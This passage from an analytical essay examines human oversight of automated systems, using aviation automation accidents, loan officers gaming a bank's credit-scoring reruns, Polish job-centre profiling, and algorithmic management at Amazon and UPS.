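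R was a valid entry, so the computer gave no error message. The map display could have exposed the mistake because it showed the new course going left when Cali lay ahead, and the compass also showed the turn. The crew could also have used distance-measuring equipment, which uses radio signals to show how far the aircraft is from a ground station, whatever route is in the computer. Wiener and colleagues cite it as information the pilots had but did not use. Listening to the beacon would have been a poor check because Rozo and Romeo transmitted the same Morse letter on the same frequency.

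The airline already required a pilot who changed the route to verify the change and get the other pilot's agreement before carrying it out. Aeronautica Civil found that the pilot had done neither. Both men were short of time and were trying to set up the approach and find Tulua, which was no longer on the display and was by then behind them. They asked each other where they were and looked for the answer in the computer. They noticed that they were heading the wrong way and turned back towards Cali, but they had kept descending, and there was now a mountain between them and Cali. The ground proximity warning sounded seconds before the impact. They tried to climb, but the speedbrakes, panels on the wings that slow the aircraft, were still extended.

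These pilots could override the computer, and they did. But for a minute or two they were translators, because neither was comparing the aircraft's path with anything outside the computer. The dispatcher's drift took five years, but a change of runway can have the same effect on pilots' attention in minutes, even if they were overseeing the system properly until then.

Entering the letter R was only one cause of the crash. *Boeing 757 CFIT Accident at Cali, Colombia, Becomes Focus of Lessons Learned* (Simmon, 1998) identifies 27 errors. The investigators also blamed the crew for continuing the approach despite many signs that they should stop, and for not returning to basic radio navigation once the computer became confusing. The crew would probably have survived the wrong entry if they had climbed to a safe altitude as soon as they lost track of their position.

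### Flight 148

Air Inter Flight 148, an Airbus A320, crashed into high ground near Strasbourg on 20 January 1992, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. Pilots of the A320 used the same knob and display window to set either an angle of descent or a rate of descent. The most widely accepted explanation of the crash is that the crew entered "33" in the wrong mode. They probably wanted an angle of 3.3 degrees but had the rate mode selected, so "33" meant 3,300 feet a minute. At an assumed speed of 150 knots, a 3.3-degree path loses only about 880 feet a minute, so the aircraft would have descended almost four times as fast as they intended.

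SA Technologies, a human factors consultancy, lists the Strasbourg crash as a "possible" mode error, since nobody can be certain what the pilots meant to enter. Sarter and Woods cite it as an example of the danger of adding modes. They also describe an aircraft with this kind of shared display, where the two settings sound different when spoken but look almost the same on the panel. Reading the number back would not have been enough to catch the error. The pilots also needed to check the mode, or to compare the setting with the altimeter, which would have shown how fast they were descending.

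### Simulated automation failures

Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues tested automation bias in a 1998 simulator study. Pilots accustomed to computerised cockpits flew trips in which the automation sometimes failed, for example by loading the wrong altitude, while other instruments showed what was happening. The pilots missed about 55 per cent of these failures, according to the figure usually quoted from the study. Telling some pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference, but pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors.

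Many of these pilots did not make the comparison, even though they had correct information in front of them and knew that somebody was watching them fly. The study had no group flying without automation, so the 55 per cent figure does not measure how much automation worsens checking. The researchers also chose which failures to stage and how easy they were to see, so the figure does not mean that airline crews miss half of all failures.

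### The safety record and what aviation changed

Flying did become much safer as cockpits became more automated. Wiener and colleagues report Boeing figures showing that glass-cockpit aircraft went considerably longer between accidents that destroyed them than conventional aircraft did. Airbus data showed the same advantage, and it remained in Boeing's figures after the company added Flight 965 and two other 757 crashes. However, the newer aircraft also had better wings, engines and warning systems, and the older ones had done more of their flying when air traffic control and weather information were worse. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the improvement came from the flight computer.

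Even if the computer deserves most of the credit, that is only a reason not to remove it. A system can prevent many errors of navigation and fatigue while making wrong entries harder to notice. Airlines could keep the computer's benefits and make wrong entries easier to catch, and to some extent they have. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that designers tend to treat human variability as a liability, although few of their solutions would work without it. A pilot who leaves the programmed route because a mountain is in the way is an example of useful variability.

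An early proposal for changing training was "turn-it-off training", which would teach pilots to switch to a simpler mode or fly by hand when programming takes too much attention. Wiener and colleagues recall that a NASA researcher asked for it ten years before Flight 965. After the crash, a British test pilot still complained that airlines encouraged pilots to use automation at every opportunity. The FAA's advisory circular *Flightpath Management* (2022) now recommends that airlines train pilots in manual flying and monitoring as well as in using the automation. Practice at flying by hand addresses Bainbridge's worry about fading skill, but it helps less when a crew that can fly well is looking at the keyboard.

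Airlines now also commonly have one pilot enter a change and the other confirm it before it takes effect, and they have renamed the "pilot not flying" the "pilot monitoring". The new title helps only if that pilot has time to monitor, as the dispatcher's contract shows. If the second pilot only confirms that the screen shows R, both can agree on the wrong beacon. A better check is to compare the new course with the chart and with the expected direction of the airport.

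Aviation also added automatic checks. The NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, recommended that new airliners retract their speedbrakes automatically during an emergency climb, so that a hurried crew would not have to remember to do it. According to the FAA's *Boeing 757-223*, Flight 965 also led to a requirement for terrain awareness and warning systems. The older warning device on that aircraft worked normally, but it mainly measured height above the ground directly below, which gives little notice of a steep mountain ahead. The newer systems compare the aircraft's position and path with a stored terrain map, so they can warn a crew even when the route in the computer is exactly what somebody typed. This works only if the map and the aircraft's estimate of its position are correct.

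## Loan officers and job-centre clerks who adjust the form

Many office workers who use an optimizer cannot freely override a result they distrust. The rules either forbid them to change it or require them to justify the change in writing to a superior. They can still change the information they entered, so they go back to the form, alter an entry and run the program again.

We can call this kind of translation *input adjustment*. A person who cannot override the output, or does not dare to, changes the inputs until the output is acceptable. This person has seen the result, or can guess it, and wants a different one. The dispatcher at the depot also alters entries, but only so that the planner will accept the order, and she hardly looks at which van it is assigned to.

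### From the counter to the screen

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how officials in large Dutch agencies lost the power to change a result. The officials who awarded student grants were once *street-level bureaucrats*, Michael Lipsky's term for public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion over what those citizens get. They knew most of their students, sometimes rang them to ask how they were doing, and estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts. They could also be arbitrary. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone with a car could pay for his own education. A girl could get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes.

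The office began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print decisions. But a computer can take over a step only if the previous step produces standard inputs, so the office had to standardise its assessments and then the facts it collected for them. By the early 1980s, officials were still formally responsible for each grant, but in practice they pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal. A new law in 1986 specified the assessment in detail, and form processors replaced the officials. The processors typed in the students' forms, the computer decided and printed the letter, and a person considered the case only if the student objected.

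Bovens and Zouridis call this a *screen-level bureaucracy*. In the next stage, the *system-level bureaucracy*, students enter their own data and the form processors disappear too. The remaining staff design or manage the system, or deal with questions and objections.

Bovens and Zouridis see gains in this change. Nobody's opinion about cars or sewing can affect a computed grant, and they cite research in which the legal quality of decisions improved greatly when expert systems fully supported them. They argue that discretion has passed to the designers, who decide what a vague legal term will mean in the program. A court rejected one of these interpretations, about students' travel expenses.

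They are right about the designers, but they conclude too quickly that hardly any room remains for arbitrary power in applying the rules. At the screen-level stage, an official still fills in the form. Some entries, unlike a date of birth, require judgement, and the official may care a great deal about the result.

### A bank without overrides

Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, studied loan officers at a major European bank that based its lending decisions only on "hard" information, such as income and debts. The data cover all 242,011 consumer loan applications that the bank received between May 2008 and June 2010, which were handled by more than 5,600 officers in over 1,000 branches.

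An officer typed in the customer's details, and the program returned a rating from 1 (best) to 24 (worst). If the rating was worse than a cut-off, the program rejected the application. The officer could not override the rejection or add what she knew about the customer's character. She could drop the application, or change an entry and ask for a new rating. The bank's computers recorded 442,255 of these scoring runs, an average of 1.83 per application. At least half of the applications took only one run, but one took 69.

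The officers had a strong reason to try again. Their bonus, worth up to 25 per cent of their fixed salary, depended on how much they lent and on what terms, but not on whether customers repaid. Another unit took over each loan once the customer had signed. The fee for a successful application was about twenty times what the officer gained from improving its rating by one notch, so officers gained most by getting applications past the cut-off. The bank also ranked its officers every week.

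The rating combined five scores. One came from an outside credit agency, and three others reflected the customer's age and similar characteristics, savings account, and earlier loans. The fifth, the financial score, depended on income, costs, assets and liabilities. If *s*ᵢ are the five scores and *α* is a constant, the program estimated the probability of default as

PD = 1 / (1 + exp(*α* + Σ*s*ᵢ)).

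An officer could not change the credit agency's score, but because the scores are added together, she could offset a bad one by raising the financial score.

A loan applicant's rating depends on some entries the officer can change and others she cannot. An officer who wants the bonus but fears an audit will look for changes that bring the rating to the cut-off or better while staying close to the truth. She is then running her own search on top of the bank's program, with her pay as the objective. If many officers do this, reruns should be most common among applications that narrowly failed, and this cluster should move with the cut-off. Officers should mainly change figures that nobody will compare with a document. They should also have less success with existing customers, whose ratings depend more on their history with the bank.

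### What happened when the cut-off moved

On 1 January 2009 the bank tightened its cut-off from 14 to 11 because its managers were worried about the economy. It left the rating formula and the officers' sales targets unchanged. Applications rated 12, 13 or 14, which would have passed in December, now failed. The average number of runs changed as follows.

| Rating on the first run | Runs while the cut-off was 14 | Runs while the cut-off was 11 |
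|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 11 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 12 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| 13 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 14 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| 15 | 3.2 | 2.7 |

The number of runs jumped between ratings of 14 and 15 under the old rule, and between 11 and 12 under the new one. Customers rated 15 got fewer runs than before, probably because they were now too far from the cut-off to be worth the effort.

Berg and colleagues also used a *regression-discontinuity test*, which looks for a sudden jump at a threshold. Customers with worse ratings may have more complicated finances, which could give their officers more mistakes to correct. That would make the number of runs rise gradually as ratings worsen, but it would not explain a jump exactly at the cut-off. The test fits one curve to the applications that passed on the first run and another to those that failed, then measures the gap between the curves at the cut-off. The gap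 was significant under both cut-offs and with every version of the method the researchers tried. In their main model, which accounts for differences between customers, loans and officers, applications that failed the first run went through about 30 per cent more runs than those that passed.

This test could mislead if officers had already adjusted the first set of entries to get past the cut-off, because the customers on the two sides would then differ from the start. Unusually many first ratings should then have fallen just on the passing side, but Berg and colleagues found no sign of this. Officers also had little reason to adjust the entries before the first run, because the bank's official systems kept only the last run and most officers did not know that a separate risk-management system stored them all.

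The changes to the entries fit the same explanation. Ratings hardly moved between the first run and the last for applications that passed at first, but improved by about 0.6 of a notch on average for those that failed, mostly through the financial score. Existing customers had slightly fewer reruns. Officers could not get every applicant a loan, since about 84 per cent of the applications that failed on the first run also failed on the last.

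### One loan in thirteen minutes

On the afternoon of 4 May 2009, a loan officer entered an application for a EUR 4,000 loan in five runs, all of which Berg and colleagues reproduce.

| Time | Monthly income (EUR) | Liabilities (EUR) | Rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4:03:24 | 1,900 | 23,000 | 12 | Program rejects |
| 4:14:28 | 1,950 | 23,000 | 12 | Program rejects |
| 4:15:00 | 1,950 | 10,000 | 11 | Passes, but officer rejects |
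| 4:15:31 | 1,950 | 19,000 | 12 | Program rejects |
| 4:16:23 | 1,950 | 10,000 | 11 | Officer books the loan |

Eleven minutes passed before the second run, long enough for a customer to find a payslip showing another EUR 50. The remaining changes took less than two minutes. The officer cut the liabilities by EUR 13,000 and got the rating she needed, but then rejected the application herself and tried liabilities of EUR 19,000. When that failed, she went back to EUR 10,000.

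One such correction could have an honest reason, such as the customer remembering that he had paid off a car loan, but it is hard to think of one for the whole sequence. Perhaps 19,000 was the true figure, or perhaps the officer was looking for the smallest understatement that would work. The bank's official systems kept only the final run, which shows a customer with debts of EUR 10,000 and an acceptable rating.

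### Whether the reruns made the ratings worse

Most reruns could still have been honest corrections, so Berg and colleagues looked at which customers repaid. A loan that had needed several runs should be about as safe as any other loan with the same final rating if the officers were correcting mistakes, and riskier if they were inventing figures.

Loans with more than two runs were riskier, but mainly at the cut-off. When the cut-off was 14, loans with that rating had a one-year default rate of 12.15 per cent if they had more than two runs and 7.09 per cent if they had one or two. After the cut-off moved to 11, the rates for loans rated 11 were 10.11 and 7.83 per cent. In both periods, there was almost no difference for loans rated two notches better than the cut-off.

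Across all loans, an increase of one standard deviation in the number of runs (1.63 runs) was associated with a default rate 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points higher, compared with an average rate of 2.49 per cent. Berg and colleagues put the relative rise at 10 to 15 per cent in their introduction and 12 to 16 per cent in their detailed results.

The gap was concentrated where an extra notch earned the officer a fee. If this correlation arose only because customers with confusing finances needed more corrections and were more likely to default, they should have been riskier at every rating. Default rates were also higher when the runs followed each other quickly and when the officer had reduced the customer's recorded costs or liabilities. Officers need a document to add income but can leave out a debt without any paperwork. The customer's first rating helped to predict default, but the improvement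 between the first and last runs did not. Together, these results are convincing evidence that manipulation was common, though they cannot show which loans it affected.

The published version, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), supports the main conclusion, reporting that manipulation was widespread among officers and that low performers did more of it towards the end of the year. According to its abstract, manipulation reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. The abstract does not repeat the estimate of 10 to 15 per cent, so that figure is best credited to the 2013 working paper. The two figures measure different things. A bank lends several times its own capital, so a small rise in defaults can reduce its owners' profit by a much larger proportion.

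The finding about low performers is also more specific than the earlier evidence. In the working paper, officers who had recently closed few loans used more runs, but this link disappeared when Berg and colleagues compared each officer with their own usual behaviour. The link may therefore have reflected differences between officers more than the pressure of a bad month.

The bank later checked the documents for a random sample of loans, so the officers ran some risk of being caught. But nobody checked each loan before the bank paid out, as a separate risk manager might have done.

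### Poland's hidden answers

From 2014 to 2019, staff at Polish job centres had to use a program that sorted every unemployed person into one of three groups called assistance profiles, though they were allowed to override it. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska) reconstructs the scoring from documents made public through a leak and a lawsuit. The program answered eight of the questionnaire's 24 questions, such as those on age and education, from existing records, and a counsellor filled in the rest during an interview. Each answer scored from 0 to 8 points, and more points meant the person was supposedly harder to employ.

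People with more than 22 points went into profile II, and those with more than 59 went into profile III. Profile II gave access to the widest range of help, including training, apprenticeships and subsidised jobs. People in profile I were mostly limited to job placement. Those in profile III got almost no help in practice, but they kept free health insurance without having to look for work. According to figures published by HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, 2 per cent of unemployed people were in profile I, 65 per cent in profile II and 33 per cent in profile III.

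Applicants did not see the questionnaire. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that the ministry advised counsellors to hide the fixed answers so that people could not choose the ones that would get them more help. The questions therefore sounded open-ended. One asked what the applicant was willing or able to do to improve their chances of finding a job. The counsellor's list of answers included commuting for more than an hour and a half each way, moving house and working without a contract. An applicant might say that she would commute that far if the pay were good enough, but the list had no conditional answers, so the counsellor had to decide whether to record her as willing to commute.

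One such decision could change a person's profile. Suppose a woman has 56 points before the counsellor asks for her main reason for registering. She says she needs health insurance and would also like a job. Both are true, but the counsellor can tick only one. Ticking health insurance adds 4 points, which takes her to 60 and into profile III. Ticking help in finding work adds none, so she would stay in profile II and could apply for training. She doesn't know she has been asked to choose, and she cannot appeal the result.

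The counsellors had little time for such choices, with 234 unemployed people for each of them in 2014. Interviews averaged 5.2 minutes that December, according to ministry data, and in 2015 more than two thirds took four minutes or less. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska suspect that some counsellors skipped questions when they thought they already knew the answer.

### Why counsellors rarely used the override

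According to early ministry data that Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite, counsellors changed the program's result in only 0.58 per cent of cases. Later counts were higher but still below 4 per cent. Yet 49.3 per cent of counsellors had changed a profile at least once, so a large share of them knew how to do it.

The override rate is unlikely to have been low only because the program was usually right. *Are the algorithms misleading?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) found that the data on unemployed people were unreliable and that the designers had fitted the formula to assumptions they made in advance. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) describes counsellors who were critical of the program but reluctant to overrule it, and who sometimes worked around it without openly correcting it.

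To overrule the profile the software assigned, a counsellor had to type a justification. The software also displayed a green warning that it registered every change of profile, which the ministry could then inspect. Choosing a different answer during the interview took no extra time and looked like any other data entry, so it was the easier way for a counsellor with five minutes per person to get a different result.

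The usual psychological explanations, such as automation bias, do not cover a counsellor who suspects that a score is wrong and quietly changes an answer. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, argues that research has concentrated too much on such cognitive limits. She identifies four other kinds of influence on the Polish staff: policy, the organisation, professionalism and the technology.

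Sometimes the form had no accurate answer for counsellors to choose. It listed 22 answers to the question of what made it difficult for the person to take up work, but homelessness and a criminal record were not among them. One counsellor said she ticked "too much competition" for a homeless person if the main problem was that employers wanted an address. If the problem was hygiene, she ticked the answer about poor job-search skills and self-presentation. Another tried to find out whether the person also had a listed difficulty, such as poor health. Some made sure that a homeless person ended up in profile III whatever the score.

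### Can adjusting the form be oversight?

The counsellor might know from earlier meetings that the woman with 56 points has been looking hard for work and would benefit from a course. If the counsellor sees that "health insurance" would probably put the woman in profile III, she might tick "help in finding work" instead. She would then meet the definition of an overseer, even though she acted through the form, because she compared the likely result with independent information about the case and changed it in time. Since the woman cannot appeal, the counsellor's change may also be the only correction made in her case.

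The loan officer who typed 10,000 did something that looks the same on the screen. But the counsellor compared the result with what she knew about the applicant, while the officer, as far as anyone can tell, compared it with her sales target. Sterz and colleagues would say that the officer lacked fitting intentions.

Loans that officers pushed past the cut-off defaulted more often than others with the same rating, which suggests that officers were not usually changing the liabilities to correct a wrong rating. This surely happened sometimes. An officer may have known a family for twenty years and been sure that they would repay, but changing the liabilities was her only way to correct the rating because the bank gave her no way to record what she knew. For the Polish system, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska used interviews, documents and administrative statistics, which show how counsellors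 adjusted the form but not whether the people concerned were better off.

It is also unclear what "better off" would mean. A homeless man in profile III had no job-search duties, so he could not lose his health insurance for failing to meet them, but he also lost access to nearly all training. A counsellor might put him there out of kindness or because she thought he was not worth the effort, and her entries would be the same in both cases. The Dutch head of department who noticed the student's car had similar power, but superiors had to sign off on decisions under the old Dutch system. Nobody reviewed what a counsellor ticked on a hidden list.

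The counsellor also has to predict what her change will do. If she ticks an answer because it sounds sympathetic, without realising it is worth eight points, she may harm the person she wants to help. So adjusting inputs can be real oversight of a single case when the operator has independent information, uses it for the right purpose and understands the scoring. Other people will find it very hard to tell from the record whether those conditions were met.

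### What the system's owner does not learn

Even a well-judged adjustment removes the evidence that the program was wrong. Imagine 1,000 interviews in which the program would give the wrong profile to 100 people. The counsellors notice 60 of these errors. They override six openly and prevent the other 54 by choosing different answers. Those 60 people benefit, but the ministry sees an override rate of 0.6 per cent, the same rate it would see if the counsellors had noticed only six errors and let the other 94 through. The 54 adjusted cases count as successes because the program's result matches the final decision.

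If counsellors had overridden the system openly, the ministry would have seen that they disagreed and could have read why in their written justifications. A few hundred justifications that mentioned homelessness might have persuaded someone to add it to the list. Instead, some homeless people appear in the data as victims of "too much competition", and an analyst who used those records to study unemployment would draw the wrong conclusion.

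False entries can also affect later versions of a system. The European bank calibrated its default probabilities to past defaults. If officers give enough customers a rating of 11 when they should be rated 12, a larger share of customers rated 11 will default. The next calibration will then assign that rating a higher default probability, and since the interest rate depends on the rating, correctly rated customers may have to pay more.

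Agarwal and Ben-David (2014), in *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*, provide related evidence from a controlled experiment at a bank that began paying some officers by loan volume. Those officers made 31 per cent more new loans, and the default rate rose by 24 per cent, although the recorded characteristics of the approved loans had not changed. The bank's model could no longer predict defaults. Agarwal and Ben-David attribute this to officers overlooking unfavourable "soft" information, such as a bad impression of the customer, and not to false entries. Even so, the bank's records looked normal while its loans got worse, as happens when officers adjust inputs.

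Poland's ministry had planned to place about 20 per cent of people in profile I, 60 per cent in profile II and 20 per cent in profile III. It later changed these targets and adjusted the formula to match. Far fewer people than planned were placed in profile I, but the ministry could not tell from the profiles alone how much of the gap came from the formula and how much from the counsellors' choices.

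The clearest criticism of the system came from outside the job centres. Poland's Supreme Audit Office concluded that excluding people in profile III from most help was discriminatory, and the Constitutional Tribunal found the rules on using personal data unconstitutional on procedural grounds. The government withdrew the program in 2019. Counsellors had known for years that the form had no suitable answer for a homeless person, but they passed little of what they knew to the ministry through overrides.

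## Workers and managers under algorithmic management

A warehouse worker with a handheld scanner has almost no choice about what is recorded, unlike a job-centre counsellor, who can choose between the answers on a form. Kellogg, Valentine and Christin (2020), in *Algorithms at Work*, describe a warehouse company whose scanners recorded small details of people's work, such as arriving late or searching the wrong bin. The software turned these records into a score for each worker and, if the score stayed too low, alerted a manager, whose job was to redirect the worker.

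Suppose a worker searches a bin for a kettle that a colleague put somewhere else. The search lowers her score, even though she is the first person to discover the mistake. Her manager sees the score but not the bin. If he walks over and asks what happened, he can discount the low score and have someone look for the kettle. If he has forty people to supervise and just tells her to speed up, he relays the software's assessment without checking it, much as she relayed data to the software.

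In this kind of translation, which we can call *relaying*, workers supply a system with data and carry out its instructions, and their supervisors pass both along without an effective check. The worker with the scanner has not drifted, because nobody asked her to oversee the software. Her manager has drifted if he has a duty to judge whether alerts are fair but has gradually stopped doing so.

### Direction, evaluation and discipline

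Kellogg and colleagues review research on what others call *algorithmic management*, the use of software to assign, direct, rate or discipline workers. They follow an older theory of the workplace that divides managers' control into direction, evaluation and discipline, and identify two ways employers use software for each.

| Part of control | Mechanism | Example in Kellogg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
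| Direction | Recommending a choice | A crisis helpline's software tells volunteers which text messages to answer first |
| Direction | Restricting information or actions | Food-delivery apps show couriers only some of the available shifts and orders |
| Evaluation | Recording behaviour | Trucking companies track drivers' speed, braking, idling and lane departures |
| Evaluation | Rating performance | One company gives each contractor a single score that combines ratings from managers, colleagues and clients |
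| Discipline | Replacing workers | Ride-hailing platforms deactivate drivers with low ratings |
| Discipline | Rewarding workers | Employers use ideas from game design to make compliance more fun |

Some of these uses help people. Using its software, the helpline found that the word "ibuprofen" was 16 times more likely than "suicide" to predict that the sender needed emergency aid. A volunteer would probably have guessed the opposite. Moving such messages up the queue cut the response time for people at high risk from 120 seconds to 39.

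The same review describes workers who could not tell what a recommendation was based on. A telecommunications company gave its salespeople a machine-learning program that picked which customers to approach. They worked on commission, and the program's choices often conflicted with their own, so they only pretended to follow it. The company eventually fired many of them, though the firings do not show whose choices were better. At Amazon's warehouses, software placed goods wherever there was space. When it broke down, workers could not find items, and even a supervisor who knew the building well would have been little help.

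Algorithmic management also varies in what it leaves for the line manager to do. *Algorithmic Management* summarises a scheme by Wood that has three levels. At the "conditional" level, managers are expected to intervene when the system prompts them. At the "high" level, the system runs without needing them, and at the "full" level, they cannot intervene at all. The warehouse alerts fit the conditional level, which provides only limited oversight because the manager checks only what the software flags. If a worker keeps a high score by throwing fragile parcels, the manager gets no alert, just as the dispatcher at the furniture depot gets no message about a bad schedule built from acceptable entries.

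### Amazon's vendor managers

Managers have more to lose when software takes over their own decisions. Amazon's vendor managers used to do the company's buying. A manager working with the detergent brand Tide, for example, would decide how much each warehouse needed and when, negotiate the price and place the order. TheWrap's *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*, an excerpt from a book by the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, describes how this changed.

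In 2012 Amazon's leaders began to examine whether people needed to do this work, and Ralf Herbrich joined the company as its director of machine learning. Textbook forecasting methods worked for perhaps 1,000 products, but Amazon had 20 million, and the methods failed on those that sold only occasionally. Herbrich's team tested each new formula by simulating the previous year's orders and comparing the results with the actual orders. When the forecasts were good enough, Amazon displayed them on vendor managers' screens to help with their decisions.

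At this stage the vendor managers checked the software's output. The Los Angeles Times' *Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago* (2018), a Bloomberg report based on accounts from current and former employees, says that the managers could easily override the software at first. If a brand told its vendor manager about a coming advertising campaign, the manager could order more than the algorithm suggested. This was a proper check because the algorithm could not predict the extra demand.

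In 2015 the project was named "Hands off the Wheel". Senior managers set high targets for the share of actions that retail staff should leave entirely to the software. Anyone who overrode it had to justify the decision, and some changes needed approval from a category manager, a senior executive. Vendor managers grew reluctant to intervene.

Vendor managers also lost a source of information. According to the Los Angeles Times report, Amazon moved the negotiation of brief sales called "lightning deals" to an online portal around 2016. Suppliers entered their offers, and software decided whether Amazon would accept each deal and how many units to buy. A vendor manager who no longer talks to a supplier is less likely to hear about an advertising campaign, so she has fewer good reasons to override an order, even if she is still allowed to.

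Neither account gives the share of orders that vendor managers overrode. Even a low share would be weak evidence that the software was right, because Amazon had made a low override rate a goal in itself.

In TheWrap's *Instead of mass firings, the company assigned displaced workers*, another excerpt from the book, Herbrich says that the vendor managers' job shifted from "making the outputs" to "changing the inputs". When the software made a mistake, they had to work out which input was wrong. He also says that a vendor manager once handled a few hundred products and now handles between 10,000 and 100,000, though Amazon said that these figures were only illustrative. A manager with 10,000 products and a 40-hour week would have about 14 seconds a week for each product.

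In one example of a wrong input, Amazon's forecasts for basic clothing were poor, and Herbrich, the head of machine learning, could not believe that white socks were hard to predict. He ordered a review, which found that the company had 58,000 colour categories and that misspelt and nonstandard names had made the forecasts less accurate. The forecasts recovered once Amazon standardised the colours. Correcting the colours was input work, but it began with an output check, because Herbrich compared the forecasts with what he knew about socks. Kantrowitz calls the vendor managers "more auditors than doers", but auditing requires time and an outside record to check against.

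Many vendor managers left the role. One former employee told Kantrowitz that some categories had gone from twelve people to three in two years, and that most of his former colleagues had become product or program managers. Amazon says the purpose is to move people to new products, not to eliminate jobs. Only the vendor managers who stayed have drifted, since those who took new jobs no longer have a duty to check the orders. The ones who stayed kept their title but had far less say over what Amazon bought. This drift was deliberate, since the company set targets for it.

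Amazon's decision to use the software may still have been a good one. Elaine Kwon, who was a vendor manager from 2014 to 2016 and saw much of her job disappear, called the software "a better model". The evidence consists of Amazon's own simulations and the opinions of people who worked there, so it is hard to say how much better the software was, or for which products.

### UPS drivers and planners

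At the delivery company UPS, software called ORION sets the order of each driver's daily deliveries. Drivers may still overrule it, but doing so too often counts against them. Holland, Levis and colleagues (2017) tell ORION's history from inside the company in *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes*.

Before ORION, UPS's industrial engineers drew up a "base route" through each area, and drivers adjusted it using their own judgement. Originally, a driver would look at the first few packages in the van, work out a route in his head, then repeat this for the next few. UPS's first attempt to compute the sequence of stops failed. The program scheduled deliveries to businesses near the end of the day, when drivers were supposed to be collecting packages there. Routes changed so much from day to day that drivers had to hunt for packages in the van. The maps put customers in the wrong places. UPS stopped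 the tests and gave the team twelve months to make the idea work.

The team spent months building routes by hand, at first for a single route with several days of data, to find out what a good one looked like. It then added a preference for keeping each customer at roughly the usual place in the sequence. In simplified notation, ORION looks for a route that minimises

Σ *c*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢⱼ + Σ (*wW*ₖ + *l*ₖ*L*ₖ + *e*ₖ*E*ₖ + *d*ₖ*D*ₖ).

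Here *c*ᵢⱼ is the cost of serving customer *i* and driving on to customer *j*, and *x*ᵢⱼ is 1 if *j* comes straight after *i* and 0 otherwise. For each customer *k*, *W*ₖ is how long the driver waits and *L*ₖ is how late he arrives. *E*ₖ and *D*ₖ count how many places too early or too late the customer comes in the sequence. The matching penalties are *w*, *l*, *e* and *d*. The *E* and *D* terms brought some of the drivers' routine into the formula. UPS also raised the cost of left turns and of zigzagging across busy streets, because both can cause accidents.

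UPS's local planners, the closest equivalent to the dispatcher at the furniture depot, kept part of their job after ORION arrived. They still decided how many vans to send and which area each would serve. They could change the range of places allowed for a customer, or add a time buffer on a congested route. They also studied how the base route affected ORION's routes and adjusted it, which saved more money. So the planners could set some of the weights, had some idea of the effects, and learned from the outputs. This evidence suggests they had not drifted, though it comes from UPS itself. In *Buzzwords, Hidden Dimensions, and Innovation*, Jack Levis, who led the project, told Chiappinelli that UPS was also working on software to assign packages to vans.

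The maps needed far more work than the planners could do. At the time of Holland and colleagues' paper, 700 people were working full time on introducing ORION, and each route took about six days to prepare. Rosenbush and Stevens (2015) report in *At UPS, the Algorithm Is the Driver* that trainers spent the first day correcting maps, using satellite images and asking drivers about small details of their routes. On the fourth and fifth days, they rode with the driver and tried to work out what ORION was getting wrong. Drivers therefore prepared inputs and helped check outputs during that week, and the trainers had time to listen to them.

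Once a route was in use, the driver's handheld computer showed both ORION's sequence and the older one. Drivers could choose either, but UPS asked them to explain if they did not use ORION's. Transport Topics' *UPS Routing Program ORION Helps Drivers Trim Miles, Reduce Costs* reports that UPS encouraged drivers to use their judgement, for example by making an extra stop when they were ahead of schedule.

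TDU's *Meet ORION* (2014), from a reform group within the drivers' union, gives a less friendly account. It says UPS wanted drivers to follow the sequence 85 per cent of the time, and that managers called in and harassed those who fell short. If the company counted by stop, a driver with 120 stops could make 18 of them out of order. TDU was campaigning against the company's use of such technology, so its word "harassed" needs some caution. But BSR's *Looking Under the Hood* (2016), a sympathetic case study based on interviews with UPS staff, confirms that UPS treated the share of time drivers followed ORION as an early sign of success. Holland and colleagues report the miles and dollars saved, but not how often drivers left the sequence.

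Levis told Chiappinelli that UPS measured drivers on what they could control: whether they maintained their map, whether they overrode the system and whether they followed its solution. A driver who scores well on all three supplies good inputs and carries out the outputs, which comes close to the definition of a translator. Levis had a reason for this, since one driver cannot control the company's total savings and ORION's changes to the base route were, on average, better than the drivers'. But a driver who avoids a flooded road scores the same as one who ignores ORION out of habit, unless somebody reads the explanation.

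Drivers also found it hard to judge the sequence. In 2016 planners could see it on a map during the day, but drivers could check a map only at a kiosk before leaving, and on the road they saw only the list of stops. ORION might tell a driver to pass three houses and return later because stopping now would make him late somewhere else. Levis said drivers hated this. One driver told Rosenbush and Stevens that the program had added miles and left turns to his urban routes. UPS replied that ORION did not direct drivers to break safety rules. Holland and colleagues admit that some drivers can do better than ORION, which misses many things a person would easily notice.

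ORION has probably saved UPS a great deal of money. It cost about $295 million to develop and introduce, and by the end of 2015 it had saved $320 million, according to estimates checked by a finance group outside the project. The total doesn't separate savings due to drivers following the sequence from savings due to better maps or planning.

The drivers lost discretion, but this was not drift as defined here, because they had made the sequence themselves and had no program to check. ORION took most of that decision away and gave them a limited right to overrule it. A supervisor who calls in a driver about a low score, by contrast, can check the system by asking about the road and reporting a fault in the map, but he is relaying if he only repeats the target. ORION made such reports fairly easy, because a user could press a key to send a route and a question to the experts who maintained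 the algorithm. Poland's ministry got no such reports when its counsellors quietly ticked a different answer.

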